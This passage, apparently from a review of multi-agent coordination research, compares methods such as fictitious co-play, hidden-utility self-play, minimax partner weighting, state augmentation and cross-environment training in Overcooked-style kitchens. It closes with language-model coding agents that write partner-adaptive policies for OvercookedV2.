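so the learner goes on stepping left. After a second right step the probability rises to 0.0162 / 0.0260, or about 0.62, and the learner switches. With an evenly divided pool, it would have switched after one. And if no partner in the pool favours right, the prior is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it. A real network isn't an exact Bayesian, so what it does with a type missing from its pool depends on how it happens to generalise.

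### A partner who cooks tomatoes

Yu and colleagues built a kitchen, Distant Tomato, that exposes this problem. The cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup earns 20 points, but a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice overall.

When Yu and colleagues ran fictitious co-play in this kitchen, every self-play run converged on onion soup. More runs would probably not have helped, because every run maximised the same reward. The agent trained with this pool also learned to cook only onions. When its partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined the soup. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the agent scored 15.6 points on average. Agents trained with two other kinds of diverse population did little better, at 20.1 and 23.3.

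Yu and colleagues widened the pool by assuming that people pursue hidden goals of their own. Their method, hidden-utility self-play, writes such a goal as a weighted sum of game events:

hidden reward = w₁ × (onions put in a pot) + w₂ × (tomatoes put in a pot) + w₃ × (soups delivered) + …

The weights are random and may be negative, so a player might be rewarded for handling tomatoes or penalised for delivering soup. One player learns to maximise the hidden reward while its teammate maximises the game's normal reward. The researchers trained 36 such biased players, kept the 18 that differed most in the events they caused, and added 18 partners from a maximum entropy population. They then trained a recurrent agent with this pool, as in fictitious co-play. It scored 277.9 with the scripted tomato partner.

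They also proved that for any memoryless policy, some hidden reward makes that policy a player's best choice. So the method can, in principle, represent any person with fixed habits, but the proof doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent.

The improvement was smaller with people. Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens, and asked them to score as high as they could. In Distant Tomato, the hidden-utility agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, whereas the fictitious co-play agent never did. But the hidden-utility agent's average score was slightly lower, 332 versus 351 in one starting position and 306 versus 321 in the other. These differences are small compared with the variation between games. Onions are the better choice in this kitchen, and when people cooked them, the two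 agents did about equally well.

The agent failed with tomatoes because the pool had given it too little experience of half-finished tomato soups, not because it failed to recognise the partner's type. It could see the tomatoes in the pot, and avoiding a mixed soup takes no inference about what the partner likes, because the right move is the same whoever put the tomatoes there. Yu and colleagues had added a training bonus in this kitchen for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes, but they also subtracted points for putting a tomato into an empty pot. An agent whose partners all cooked onions therefore had little chance to collect the bonus.

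For the same reason, the hidden-utility agent's success isn't evidence that it classifies its partners. The correct placements that Yu and colleagues counted were all responses to visible tomatoes. An agent that classified its partner would fetch a tomato while the pots were still empty if that partner had favoured tomatoes earlier in the game.

Adding partners to a pool can also make the agent worse. When Yu and colleagues skipped the filtering step and kept all 36 biased players, the pool grew from 36 to 54 partners. The agent's score with cloned humans fell from about 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit and from about 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring. Yu and colleagues blame near-duplicate partners. In Bayesian terms, ten partners with the same habit give that habit ten times the prior weight of one. Skipping the filter also raised the share of biased players from half to two-thirds, which may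 account for some of the drop.

### Choosing partners for the worst case

Even with a fixed pool, a researcher can change how often each partner appears. Zhao and colleagues note that maximising the average score favours partners who are easy to work with. In an invented example, raising the score with a good partner from 200 to 230 adds more to the average than doubling the score with a poor one from 20 to 40. They therefore ranked partners by how badly the agent did with them and trained it with the difficult ones more often. This improved their results with cloned humans. When Yu and colleagues tried it in their own version of the method, scores fell from about 110 to 97 in Counter Circuit, and the effects elsewhere were mixed.

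Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, took the idea to its limit. They treat the choice of partners as a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities β:

choose the policy π that maximises the minimum over β of Σ β(partner) × score(π, partner).

During training, the policy shifts towards higher scores while β shifts towards the partners with whom the policy does worst. The solution maximises the policy's lowest score with any partner in the pool, whereas uniform sampling guarantees only the best average score when all partners are equally likely. A second version replaces the score with regret, which is the best score any policy could get with a partner minus the score the policy gets. A partner with whom every policy fails has zero regret, so it drops out of training.

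Villin and colleagues tested both versions in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The policy played against a pool of nine simple strategies, including constant cooperation, constant defection and tit-for-tat, and against copies of itself. It could base every move on the full history.

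| How training chose partners | Average score | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| To minimise the policy's score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| To maximise the policy's regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Uniform sampling produced a policy close to "cooperate until the partner defects", which treats partners differently according to what they have done. Training to maximise the worst score produced a policy that mostly defects. The worst partner always defects, so a policy can earn at most 3 points with it, and only by defecting from the start. Training therefore concentrated on that partner, and the policy never learned what to do with a cooperative one. Two copies of this policy earn 3 points each, whereas two cooperators would earn 12 each, which accounts for the regret of 9. The pool, the game and the available memory were the same in both cases,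 so changing only the weights on the partners removed most of the conditional behaviour.

Worst-case training doesn't always have this effect. In the corridor, an agent that copies its partner's previous step matches 82% of the time with both left-favouring and right-favouring partners. An agent that ignores the past matches at most 50% of the time with at least one of them, so worst-case training would reward memory. If the agent had no memory, worst-case training would favour tossing a coin, which is like using both pots equally whoever the partner is.

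Villin and colleagues trained recurrent agents with a pool of ten partners in two cooking kitchens. With unfamiliar partners, worst-case training averaged 196 points against 151 for uniform sampling, and its worst score was 66 against 34. It also averaged more with the training partners (267 against 210). Uniform sampling is meant to maximise that average, so it had evidently stopped short of its optimum. They suggest that the shifting mix of partners worked like a curriculum and made learning easier, so the gain need not come from focusing on the worst case itself.

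The method becomes riskier when the adversary can invent partners instead of choosing them from a pool. A partner that learns to lower the agent's score can throw the game, which *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls self-sabotage. Chaudhary and colleagues found that searching for regret gave better results than searching for low scores, and explored a wider range of partners. Searching for regret does not fully prevent sabotage, because a partner can play well with its own teammate and still ruin the game for the agent. *ROTATE* (2025) therefore requires partners to be competent in all the states that arise in training, including those they steer the agent into. It also describes two teammates, one that always fetches the first of two objects and one that always fetches the second, and notes that every policy has some regret with at least one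 of them. An agent in the corridor has the same problem at a first meeting, when it must step before seeing its partner act.

Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners outside the pool. If every new partner's action probabilities are within a distance ε of some training partner's, the worst score falls by less than ε × T² × r / 2, where T is the number of timesteps and r is the largest reward in one step. In a kitchen game with 400 timesteps and 20 points per soup, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 16,000 points, far more than anyone can score. The guarantee is therefore useful only in very short games or with nearly identical partners. A cook who wants tomatoes, for example, acts very differently from every expert in an onion-only pool.

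## Cooperation with strangers without recognising them

The onion-trained agents ruined tomato soups because they had hardly practised with half-finished ones. Gessler and colleagues found that most failures between strangers in the original kitchens have a similar cause. They distinguish three reasons why two agents that do well with copies of themselves may do badly together. Training may have stalled and left one of them a poor player, both may play well but fail in situations that their own habits never produce, or their conventions may be incompatible. Recognising the partner mainly helps with incompatible conventions, whereas an agent that fails in unfamiliar situations needs more practice.

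### The button game

Gessler and colleagues built a small game in which unfamiliar situations are the only difficulty. One agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and another, Bob, has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, numbered from zero. Each button controls two light bulbs. Button a lights bulb 2a if Alice saw a cat and bulb 2a + 1 if she saw a dog. Bob sees only the lit bulb. A correct guess earns both players 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10.

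An even-numbered bulb therefore always means a cat, and an odd-numbered one always means a dog. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on a code, because every button reveals the answer. But when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play and then swapped the partners, the new pairs failed. Each Bob had learned the meanings of only the bulbs for the buttons its own Alice usually pressed.

Suppose there are five buttons and each Alice settles on one at random. A Bob that meets another pair's Alice sees a familiar bulb one time in five and earns 10 points. Otherwise, it guesses arbitrarily and earns nothing on average. Its expected score is 2 points, compared with 10 in self-play.

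Gessler and colleagues then trained one more Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random. This Bob scored perfectly with all ten other partners. It had trained with only one partner, but that partner had lit every bulb. It could not have recognised its partners, because the game ends after one guess and Bob has no earlier behaviour to go on.

### Practising in the states that strangers produce

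The kitchen agents that Carroll and colleagues released have similar trouble. Gessler and colleagues played with them in Cramped Room, the simplest layout, and put plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it back, although they could do every step needed to make the next soup.

To find out how much of the problem came from unfamiliar states, Gessler and colleagues changed where the training games began. They trained ten agents side by side for ten rounds, keeping the total amount of training the same as in standard self-play. At the start of each round, every agent played some games with every other, and the researchers saved every tenth state in a shared buffer. The agents did not learn from these games. Each agent then trained in ordinary self-play, except that every game started from a state drawn at random from the buffer. An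 agent might therefore have to recover, with a copy of itself as its partner, from a muddle that two other agents had created.

The table gives average scores over 500 games for each pairing.

| Kitchen | Standard training, self-play | Standard training, cross-play | Augmented states, self-play | Augmented states, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
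| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and some pairs that had failed completely now delivered soups. Partner recognition cannot explain these gains because the agents, like those that Carroll and colleagues trained, were type-invariant by construction, since they had feed-forward networks and saw the whole kitchen.

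The test was somewhat easier than playing with true strangers. The same ten agents filled the buffer and later met in cross-play, so each had already practised in states that its test partners had helped to create. Sharing a buffer may also have led all ten to play more similarly.

Cross-play scores are still 44 points below self-play in Counter Circuit and 71 points below in Coordination Ring, about a quarter of the self-play score in each. Gessler and colleagues point out that Counter Circuit is larger than the other kitchens, so it has more states to cover. In Coordination Ring, some agents discovered a faster method worth about 300 points while others stayed near 200, and pairing a fast cook with a slow one may lower the score even if their conventions don't clash. Agents with memory might also close part of the gap by learning their partner's habits, but the experiment did not include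 any. In most of the redesigned OvercookedV2 kitchens, where one cook lacks information that the other has, most of the gap remained after the same training.

### Varying the kitchens instead of the partners

Another way to show an agent more situations is to keep changing the kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents purely in self-play but gave them a new layout in every game. In simplified notation, population methods such as fictitious co-play maximise

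average over partners of score(π, partner, one fixed kitchen),

whereas cross-environment cooperation maximises

average over kitchens of score(π, π, kitchen).

The agent's only partner is its own current copy.

Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small grid with two green squares. The two agents start on opposite sides. They earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares, and every step costs 1 point. Self-play agents settle on an arbitrary rule, such as red goes up and blue goes down, and do badly with agents that settled on the opposite rule. Fictitious co-play did better in the layout it had trained on, but failed when the squares moved. An agent that reacts perfectly to its partner needs three steps to reach its square and then gains 2 points on each of the other 97, which gives

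(−3 + 97 × 2) / 200 = 0.955

of the theoretical maximum. Agents that had trained with randomly placed squares and starting positions scored 0.931 with new partners, in a layout that the researchers had kept out of their training.

For the full game, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five standard layouts and places onions, plates, pots and serving areas at random, making sure that the cooks can still make soup. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers trained six cross-environment agents on these kitchens for three billion timesteps each, excluding the five originals. In those originals, the agents still had a higher average cross-play score than agents trained directly in them. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen with fictitious co-play scored zero.

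Eighty people then played with the agents in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agents scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play agents did (p < 0.001), but lower than E3T agents. In E3T, an agent trains with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and also learns to predict its partner's actions. People still rated the cross-environment agents better than the E3T agents. They found the cross-environment agents the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and collided with them least often.

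Those ratings are striking because the agents had previously played only with themselves. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents learn to avoid collisions as a general norm because it helps in almost any kitchen. Stepping aside for whoever is coming is also a type-invariant rule, so the ratings do not show that the agents learned anything about the person.

Training failed in both the grid game and the kitchens when Jha and colleagues removed the agents' memory, which complicates this explanation. Even an agent that only ever meets its own copy could benefit from learning to tell partners apart, because a copy with memory can commit to a role early in the game, and its earlier moves then help to predict its later ones. Memory may also have made it easier to learn how an unfamiliar kitchen works. Jha and colleagues did not test which of these the agents used it for.

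They summarise their results on their project page as "Environment diversity > Partner diversity". A later comparison does not support such a general ranking. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained the main methods with ten seeds each and obtained these average cross-play scores.

| Kitchen | Self-play training | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment cooperation | State blocking |
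|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Fictitious co-play did much better than the cross-environment agents in two kitchens and about as well in the other two, even though the cross-environment agents trained for a hundred times as many timesteps. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method, state blocking, separately for each kitchen. It penalises the training partners for entering or approaching certain states, such as standing in a particular spot, so that they have to find other ways to do the job. The agent trains under the normal rules, half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with one of these partners. The partners provide the variety, but much of what the agent gains from it is experience of unusual states.

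### What a cross-play score leaves open

Jha and colleagues point out that agents can score well in cross-play without ever facing an unfamiliar convention, for example if every training run happens to produce the rule "always go round clockwise". They therefore also paired their cross-environment agents with agents trained by other methods. The cross-environment agents did about as well in these pairings as population-trained agents did. They conclude that their agents had learned to adapt rather than to follow a single strategy.

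The extra test makes a shared convention an unlikely explanation, but it does not distinguish an agent that works out its partner's habits from one that only responds sensibly to the current situation.

In Kang and colleagues' other game, agents can cooperate well with strangers by responding only to the current state. Four agents start in the centre of a small grid with four goals around them, and they earn the most when each stands on a different goal. The goals can be divided among the agents in 24 ways, so separate training runs easily produce different conventions. Agents trained in self-play scored 990 with their own copies but only 77 with strangers. Fictitious co-play raised the score with strangers to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

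These agents had no memory, and their only information about the others was the current state and a prediction of the others' next moves based on that state. They were therefore type-invariant, yet they coordinated almost perfectly with agents they had never met. They also had the highest average score with partners trained by other methods, so a shared convention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Presumably they could see which goals the others were approaching and head for a free one. An agent that can watch its partner and respond in time has little need to know who the partner is, as in the corridor when the partner steps first.

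Cross-play is still a useful measure of how well strangers work together, although it doesn't show how they do it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) reports an experiment with several versions of one training method, which differed in the kinds of coding details that vary between laboratories. Agents cooperated about as well across versions as they did across seeds of the same version. The experiment covered only one game, but it suggests that pairing seeds is a reasonable substitute for pairing agents built by independent teams.

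Low scores are ambiguous too. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, note that a drop in score after swapping partners shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or when the players used it. They studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about cards. For every card played, they calculated how likely it was to be a mistake if hints had only their literal meaning. People made mistakes 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, which Fukushima and Puphal attribute to conventions that give hints extra meaning. For the agents that relied most on such conventions, the difference was 22 percentage points. Yet those agents averaged about 24 points per game and the people about 19, so the scores alone would have been misleading about who read more into the hints.

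### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Jha and colleagues also tried varying both the kitchen and the partner by combining their method with E3T's randomly acting partner. The cross-play score in the five original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the extra noise required larger networks and longer training. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, later varied both again, using frozen partners instead of noisy ones.

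In their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, they first trained several agents separately by cross-environment cooperation and saved early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trained with 18 of these frozen versions, from six of the runs. This is fictitious co-play with a newly generated kitchen in every game.

In a foraging task, training with varied partners helped agents cooperate with new ones. Two agents move around a grid with two goals, and they earn a reward only when both stay at the same goal. Zhang and colleagues kept some goal positions and some partners out of training. Agents trained by ordinary self-play or fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Cross-environment agents coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the partners and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied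 partners.

An agent can form a convention even when the goals keep moving, because some conventions fit any layout. Suppose one agent has learned "meet at the higher goal" and another "meet at the goal further left". Each rule works perfectly in self-play wherever the goals are, so moving them gives neither agent a reason to change. When the two agents are paired, they choose the same goal only about half the time. These rules are hypothetical, and Zhang and colleagues do not report which ones their agents followed. They conclude, however, that varied environments alone did not prevent conventions in this task.

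The kitchen agents also had conventions. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some agents carrying an onion set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the partners in their pool were about as varied as those in an ordinary fictitious co-play pool, so the new method's advantage does not seem to come from an unusually varied set of partners.

The new agent also had a second task, which was to predict the next state of the game. A recurrent network summarises everything the agent has seen so far as a list of numbers, z. One part of the network uses z to choose an action, and another uses z and that action to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later. Training maximises

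average total reward − λ × average of [ −log P(actual next state | z, own action) ],

where λ sets how much the predictions count. Because the next state depends partly on the partner's move, good predictions require z to contain information about what the partner is likely to do. Without the prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

In the study with 73 people, each participant played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either the Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring kitchen. The new agents outscored the other five kinds, even though they had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five had. Participants also rated the new agents as more adaptive and less frustrating. These results alone fit both of the earlier explanations.

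Zhang and colleagues therefore looked inside the network by fitting a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the numbers in z, to guess whether the partner was an early, middle or late version. (The section on recurrent agents discusses such probes in more detail.) The guesses were better than chance and improved as the game went on. In games with people, those whom the same classifier labelled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked*. The hidden activity of a cross-environment agent did not reveal the partner's stage in this way.

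That comparison leaves the cause uncertain, because the cross-environment agent had neither varied partners nor the prediction task. Decoding a partner's skill from z also does not show that the agent uses that information. A kitchen soon looks different with a novice in it than with an expert, and z has to describe the kitchen in detail to predict what happens next, so the classifier may partly be inferring skill from the state of the kitchen.

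A further test avoids this problem by holding the state fixed. Zhang and colleagues recorded 8,000 games and picked out states that an agent had reached more than ten times with partners of every stage, ignoring the first ten steps of each game. For each state, they compared the agent's action probabilities across the three stages by calculating the mutual information between action and stage. This is zero if the agent acts the same way with everyone. If it always used the right pot with experts, always used the top pot with novices, and chose evenly with partners in between, the figure would be

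1 − (0 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 bits.

The 1 is the uncertainty about the agent's choice when the stage is unknown, and the fraction is the average uncertainty left once the stage is known. In all five original kitchens, every agent's average was higher than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

In one example from Coordination Ring, the top pot holds two onions, the right pot holds one, and the agent is standing near the right pot with another onion. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the right pot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it expects the partner to bring the remaining onion. With a poorly trained partner, the agent more often walks to the top pot, where its onion completes a soup.

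This comparison, which the scores could not provide, is good evidence that these agents are not type-invariant, but it is not quite conclusive. A pair with a novice may reach a given state later in the game than a pair with an expert, and an agent with memory could be responding to the time elapsed or to its own earlier moves. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure how many of the extra soups came from treating partners differently. They describe z as capturing broad skill rather than a particular partner's intentions. The test compared only levels of training, so it does not show whether the agent also treats a clockwise expert differently from an anticlockwise one.

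## Kitchens where no fixed policy works

In the original kitchens, an agent can do fairly well with strangers by watching what they do and responding sensibly. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that this isn't enough. Each cook sees only the cells within two steps, and only one cook can read the current recipe. Each of the two possible recipes uses three pieces of a single ingredient. A correct soup still earns 20 points, and the game then picks a new recipe at random.

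The layouts differ in how the informed cook can tell the other cook the recipe. In some, the informed cook can press a button that displays the recipe, but loses 5 points for doing so. In others, the informed cook can start the soup by putting the right ingredient into a shared pot. The two layouts used for testing offer neither option. The informed cook can make signals, but they have no built-in meaning, and a wrong soup loses 20 points. Both cooks find out when a delivery was correct, so they can use this feedback to settle on a code during the game.

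### One kitchen, step by step

The smaller of these layouts, Test-Time Simple, has two rooms. The details here come from the map in CoGrid's *Overcooked V2*, a re-implementation that is not an exact replica. The agent on the left, the sender, can read the recipe and pick up broccoli, which belongs in neither soup. It can put the broccoli on any of three counters in a column along the edge of its room. The agent on the right, the cook, has everything else, with onions at the top of the room and tomatoes at the bottom. From beside the pot, the cook can see the three counters but not the sender.

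One sender might put broccoli on the top counter for onion soup and on the bottom counter for tomato. Another might do the opposite, which works just as well. Suppose the cook always assumes the first code and has time to deliver nine soups. With the first sender, it earns 9 × 20 = 180 points. With the second, its first soup is wrong. The recipe changes only after a correct delivery, so the sender leaves the broccoli where it is and the cook makes the same mistake with all nine soups, losing 180 points. A sender with a fixed code has the same problem with a cook who reads it the other way.

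The cook could also ignore the markers and alternate between the two soups. Gessler and colleagues added the penalty to prevent this, and they calculate that alternating would earn zero on average. But if a wrong delivery leaves the recipe unchanged, the next soup is certain to be right. The cook would then gain 20 points on about half of the recipes and break even on the rest, losing 20 points and then gaining 20. Over nine soups, it would earn about 56 points.

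A better cook would keep its first reading of the markers until the game rejects a soup, and then reverse that reading. With the second sender, it would earn −20 + 8 × 20 = 140.

| How the cook decides | Sender uses top for onion | Sender uses top for tomato | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads top as onion | 180 | −180 | 0 |
| Ignores the markers and alternates | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Reads top as onion, reverses after a rejected soup | 180 | 140 | 160 |

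The third cook is not type-invariant, because its response to the same marker depends on what happened earlier. Its advantage depends on the sender keeping the same code. If both agents reverse their codes after a rejected soup, they will misunderstand each other again.

### Fictitious co-play with strangers and with itself

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods. Other-play, the only one not yet described, randomly swaps the ingredients each agent sees during training, which discourages codes tied to a particular ingredient. The table gives average scores in the two test-time layouts.

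| Training method | Simple, own copy | Simple, strangers | Wide, own copy | Wide, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| State-augmented self-play | 161 | −55 | 137 | −12 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 | 175 | −11 |
| Fictitious co-play | 35 | 6 | 95 | 23 |

Self-play agents did well with their own copies but lost points with strangers. Practising in a wider range of states had closed much of that gap in the original kitchens, but here it left both cross-play scores negative. Fictitious co-play did best with strangers, but it scored only 6 and 23 points, or about one correct soup per game. A cook that ignored its partner and alternated could score higher on average in Test-Time Simple.

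This agent had a recurrent network, and its pool contained 24 frozen partners, three checkpoints from each of eight self-play runs. The network gave it the memory to learn a partner's conventions, and the pool gave it some incentive to do so. Its poor score with its own copy is harder to explain, since the two copies share every convention.

Training with frozen partners may have taught both copies to follow, so that each waits for the other to commit. Gessler and colleagues do not discuss this. They suggest that the agent finds its own copy unfamiliar because it never trained with one, and that a larger pool of training partners might have helped.

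The scores can't distinguish a pair that waits all game from one that delivers as many wrong soups as right ones, because both score zero. Counting deliveries would distinguish them. The demo cook layouts are some evidence against the hypothesis, at least as a full explanation. In those layouts, the informed cook can show the recipe just by starting the soup, yet fictitious co-play scored even lower with its own copy, at 22 and 45.

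The agent may not have learned the task well with anyone. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tried two other population methods in the test-time layouts, and neither scored above 24 points when paired with a copy of itself. With strangers, maximum entropy training scored 4 and 10, and GAMMA scored 7 and 10.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different, five-by-five kitchen, where fictitious co-play agents earned little when paired with themselves or with agents from other seeds. The paper attributes this to free-riding. An agent whose partners do the work can learn to leave it to them, and when two such agents are paired, neither does it. This resembles two followers waiting for each other, but it concerns who does the work rather than whose code they use. It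 is also an interpretation of low scores.

### Language models that write the policy

Gessler and colleagues concluded that these layouts needed new methods that can adapt during play. Language models at first seemed unlikely to help. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that leading models struggled to coordinate even in minimal games, largely because they misunderstood the problem and reasoned poorly about what their partners believed. Chirra and colleagues later tried newer models and let them test and revise their work.

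They used coding agents, which combine a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. Each agent received a description of the game and had two hours to write a policy as ordinary code, with a separate part for each role. It could run games between copies of its policy and revise the code, but it had no access to the internet, the game's source code or the policies from other runs. The finished policy played without the language model. In each role, it could use only what that player had seen and stored in its own memory.

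Chirra and colleagues told the agent that its policy would play with independently written partners, and warned it against "a private convention that succeeds only when both roles use this same policy". They ran each model six times, wording the instructions differently each time, and then paired the resulting policies.

| Model that wrote the policy | Simple, own copy | Simple, strangers | Wide, own copy | Wide, strangers |
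|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 | 155 | 214 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

With strangers, Claude Fable 5.1's policies lost almost nothing in the first kitchen and 13 points in the second. The strangers in this table all came from the same language model, but policies written by different models also worked together and outscored the best earlier methods. Weaker models did much worse, with GPT-5.6 Luna's policies scoring 8 and 4 with strangers.

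Two further experiments help explain where the compatibility comes from. In the first, Chirra and colleagues asked the models for policies that maximised only the score with their own copies. The stronger models then wrote policies that scored higher in self-play but had larger losses with strangers across the six main OvercookedV2 layouts. The same models could evidently write either specialised conventions or broadly compatible policies, depending on their instructions.

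In the second, the models had to write a policy in one go, without running it. GPT-6 Astra's one-shot policies averaged 119 with strangers in Test-Time Simple and 185 in Test-Time Wide. After revision, the Test-Time Simple score rose to 155, but the Test-Time Wide score fell slightly, to 177. For GPT-5.6 Luna, revision doubled the own-copy score in Test-Time Simple from 26 to 54, while the score with strangers fell from 26 to 8. Self-play feedback can pull a policy towards private conventions even when the models are warned against them. But across all the games and models in this comparison, revised policies did better with strangers than one-shot policies in 25 of 30 cases.

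### Had the models seen the kitchens before?

The language models' training text could have included Gessler and colleagues' paper and solutions to its kitchens, so Chirra and colleagues questioned four models about the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and scored zero on describing their coordination problems and drawing their maps. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six layouts but earned only about a third of the marks for the coordination problems and strategies. None of the models drew a map exactly right.

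Chirra and colleagues also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. With strangers, GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 66 in Block Grid and 77 in Pipeline Cook, while agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 31 and 36. The self-play agents did somewhat better than GPT-6 Astra's policies in Block Grid when paired with copies of themselves (90 against 74).

These checks make it unlikely that the models remembered solutions, but they don't rule out broader shared knowledge, which Chirra and colleagues acknowledge may help. For example, the onions in Test-Time Simple are at the top of the cook's room, so using the top counter for onion is a natural first choice. One of GPT-6 Astra's senders explicitly starts with a "spatially aligned code", and one of Claude Fable 5.1's also uses the top counter for the first recipe. Two policies that start with the same obvious code can communicate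 without adapting to each other.

Chirra and colleagues treat the high cross-play scores in these layouts as evidence that policies adapt to each other during play, but similar first guesses could also produce high scores. Pairing each policy with a partner that uses the reverse code, or switching off the parts of the program that adapt, would help distinguish these explanations.

### The partner model in the code

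These policies are programs, so a reader can check the code for a model of the partner. The code for GPT-6 Astra's spatially aligned sender contains one. The sender watches the pot and records which ingredient the cook adds first in response to each marker. When it later needs a particular soup, it uses a marker that has already worked for that soup. If there isn't one, it tries an untested marker, and it uses one that produced the wrong soup only as a last resort. A comment in the code states the rule as "prefer a symbol whose observed effect is correct over an untested convention".

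The sender also detects when a convention breaks down. If a marker that used to produce onion soup now leads the cook to add tomatoes, the sender erases its record of that cook and starts again. If the cook leaves the pot empty for 32 timesteps, the sender tries something else.

If a marker changes after cooking has begun, the part of the same policy that plays the cook can treat the change as a correction, revise its reading of the markers, and put the unwanted soup aside instead of delivering it. This reduces the risk of both agents reversing at once, because they can sort out a misunderstanding before a wrong delivery.

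This sender builds a small table of how its particular cook responds, and it sends different markers for the same recipe to cooks who have responded differently. The policy therefore classifies partners rather than only reacting to the kitchen, although it has no list of possible types to choose from in advance.

A sender from another GPT-6 Astra run does have such a list, which gives a probability to each of several rules that a cook might use to interpret the markers. When the cook starts a soup, the sender multiplies each rule's probability by 0.98 if the rule predicted the soup's ingredient, by 0.02 if it predicted the other ingredient and by 0.35 if it predicted no response. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

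Suppose, with invented starting values, that the sender gives 80% to "top means onion" and 20% to "top means tomato". It puts a marker on the top counter, and the cook starts a tomato soup. The probability of the second rule becomes

(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.196 / 0.212 ≈ 0.92.

This is the Bayesian updating from the corridor example, written out by a language model. The sender then chooses the marker most likely to produce the right soup from this cook. Before each update, it mixes in 15% of the original probabilities, which helps it recover if the cook changes its habits.

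Other policies adapt to their partner in only one role. In Test-Time Wide, where the cook can see the sender, a policy by Claude Fable 5.1 has the sender stand on the left for one recipe and on the right for the other, whatever the cook does. When the policy plays the cook, it weighs 17 explanations of the sender's position and direction, including that they mean nothing.

The Claude Fable 5.1 sender for Test-Time Simple comes closer to merely reacting. It has three ways to signal the second recipe, and it switches to the next signal in a fixed order if the cook does nothing for 20 timesteps or starts the wrong soup after the signal has been in place for 10 timesteps. It switches at most four times per game and does not estimate how this cook interprets each signal. But its choice of signal still depends on what the cook did earlier, so it is not type-invariant.

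### Partners the agents invented

None of these policies came from training with a diverse population. The official feedback came only from games between copies of the same policy. A learner trained by reward alone in such games gets no reward for preparing for a reversed code, because its copy never uses one. The coding agents, however, could work out from the written description of the problem that a stranger might use a different code.

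Some agents also wrote unfamiliar partners to practise with. Chirra and colleagues required every agent to keep a record of its experiments, and Claude Fable 5.1 described such partners in two entries for Test-Time Simple. Some of these partners could not interpret a signal that used two markers at once, so the agent added code to switch signals when its partner seemed confused. It then tested the new version with partners that moved at half speed, to check that it would not mistake slowness for confusion. Those pairs scored about 102 points, and the agent recorded no harmful switches.

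The policy scored 180 with its own copy both times, so the official feedback could not have shown whether these changes helped. The invented partners served some of the same purpose as a training pool and had a similar weakness. One of them signalled by the number of markers instead of their position, and the policy still could not work with it after both rounds of testing. The agent also noted that real strangers might differ from the partners it had written.

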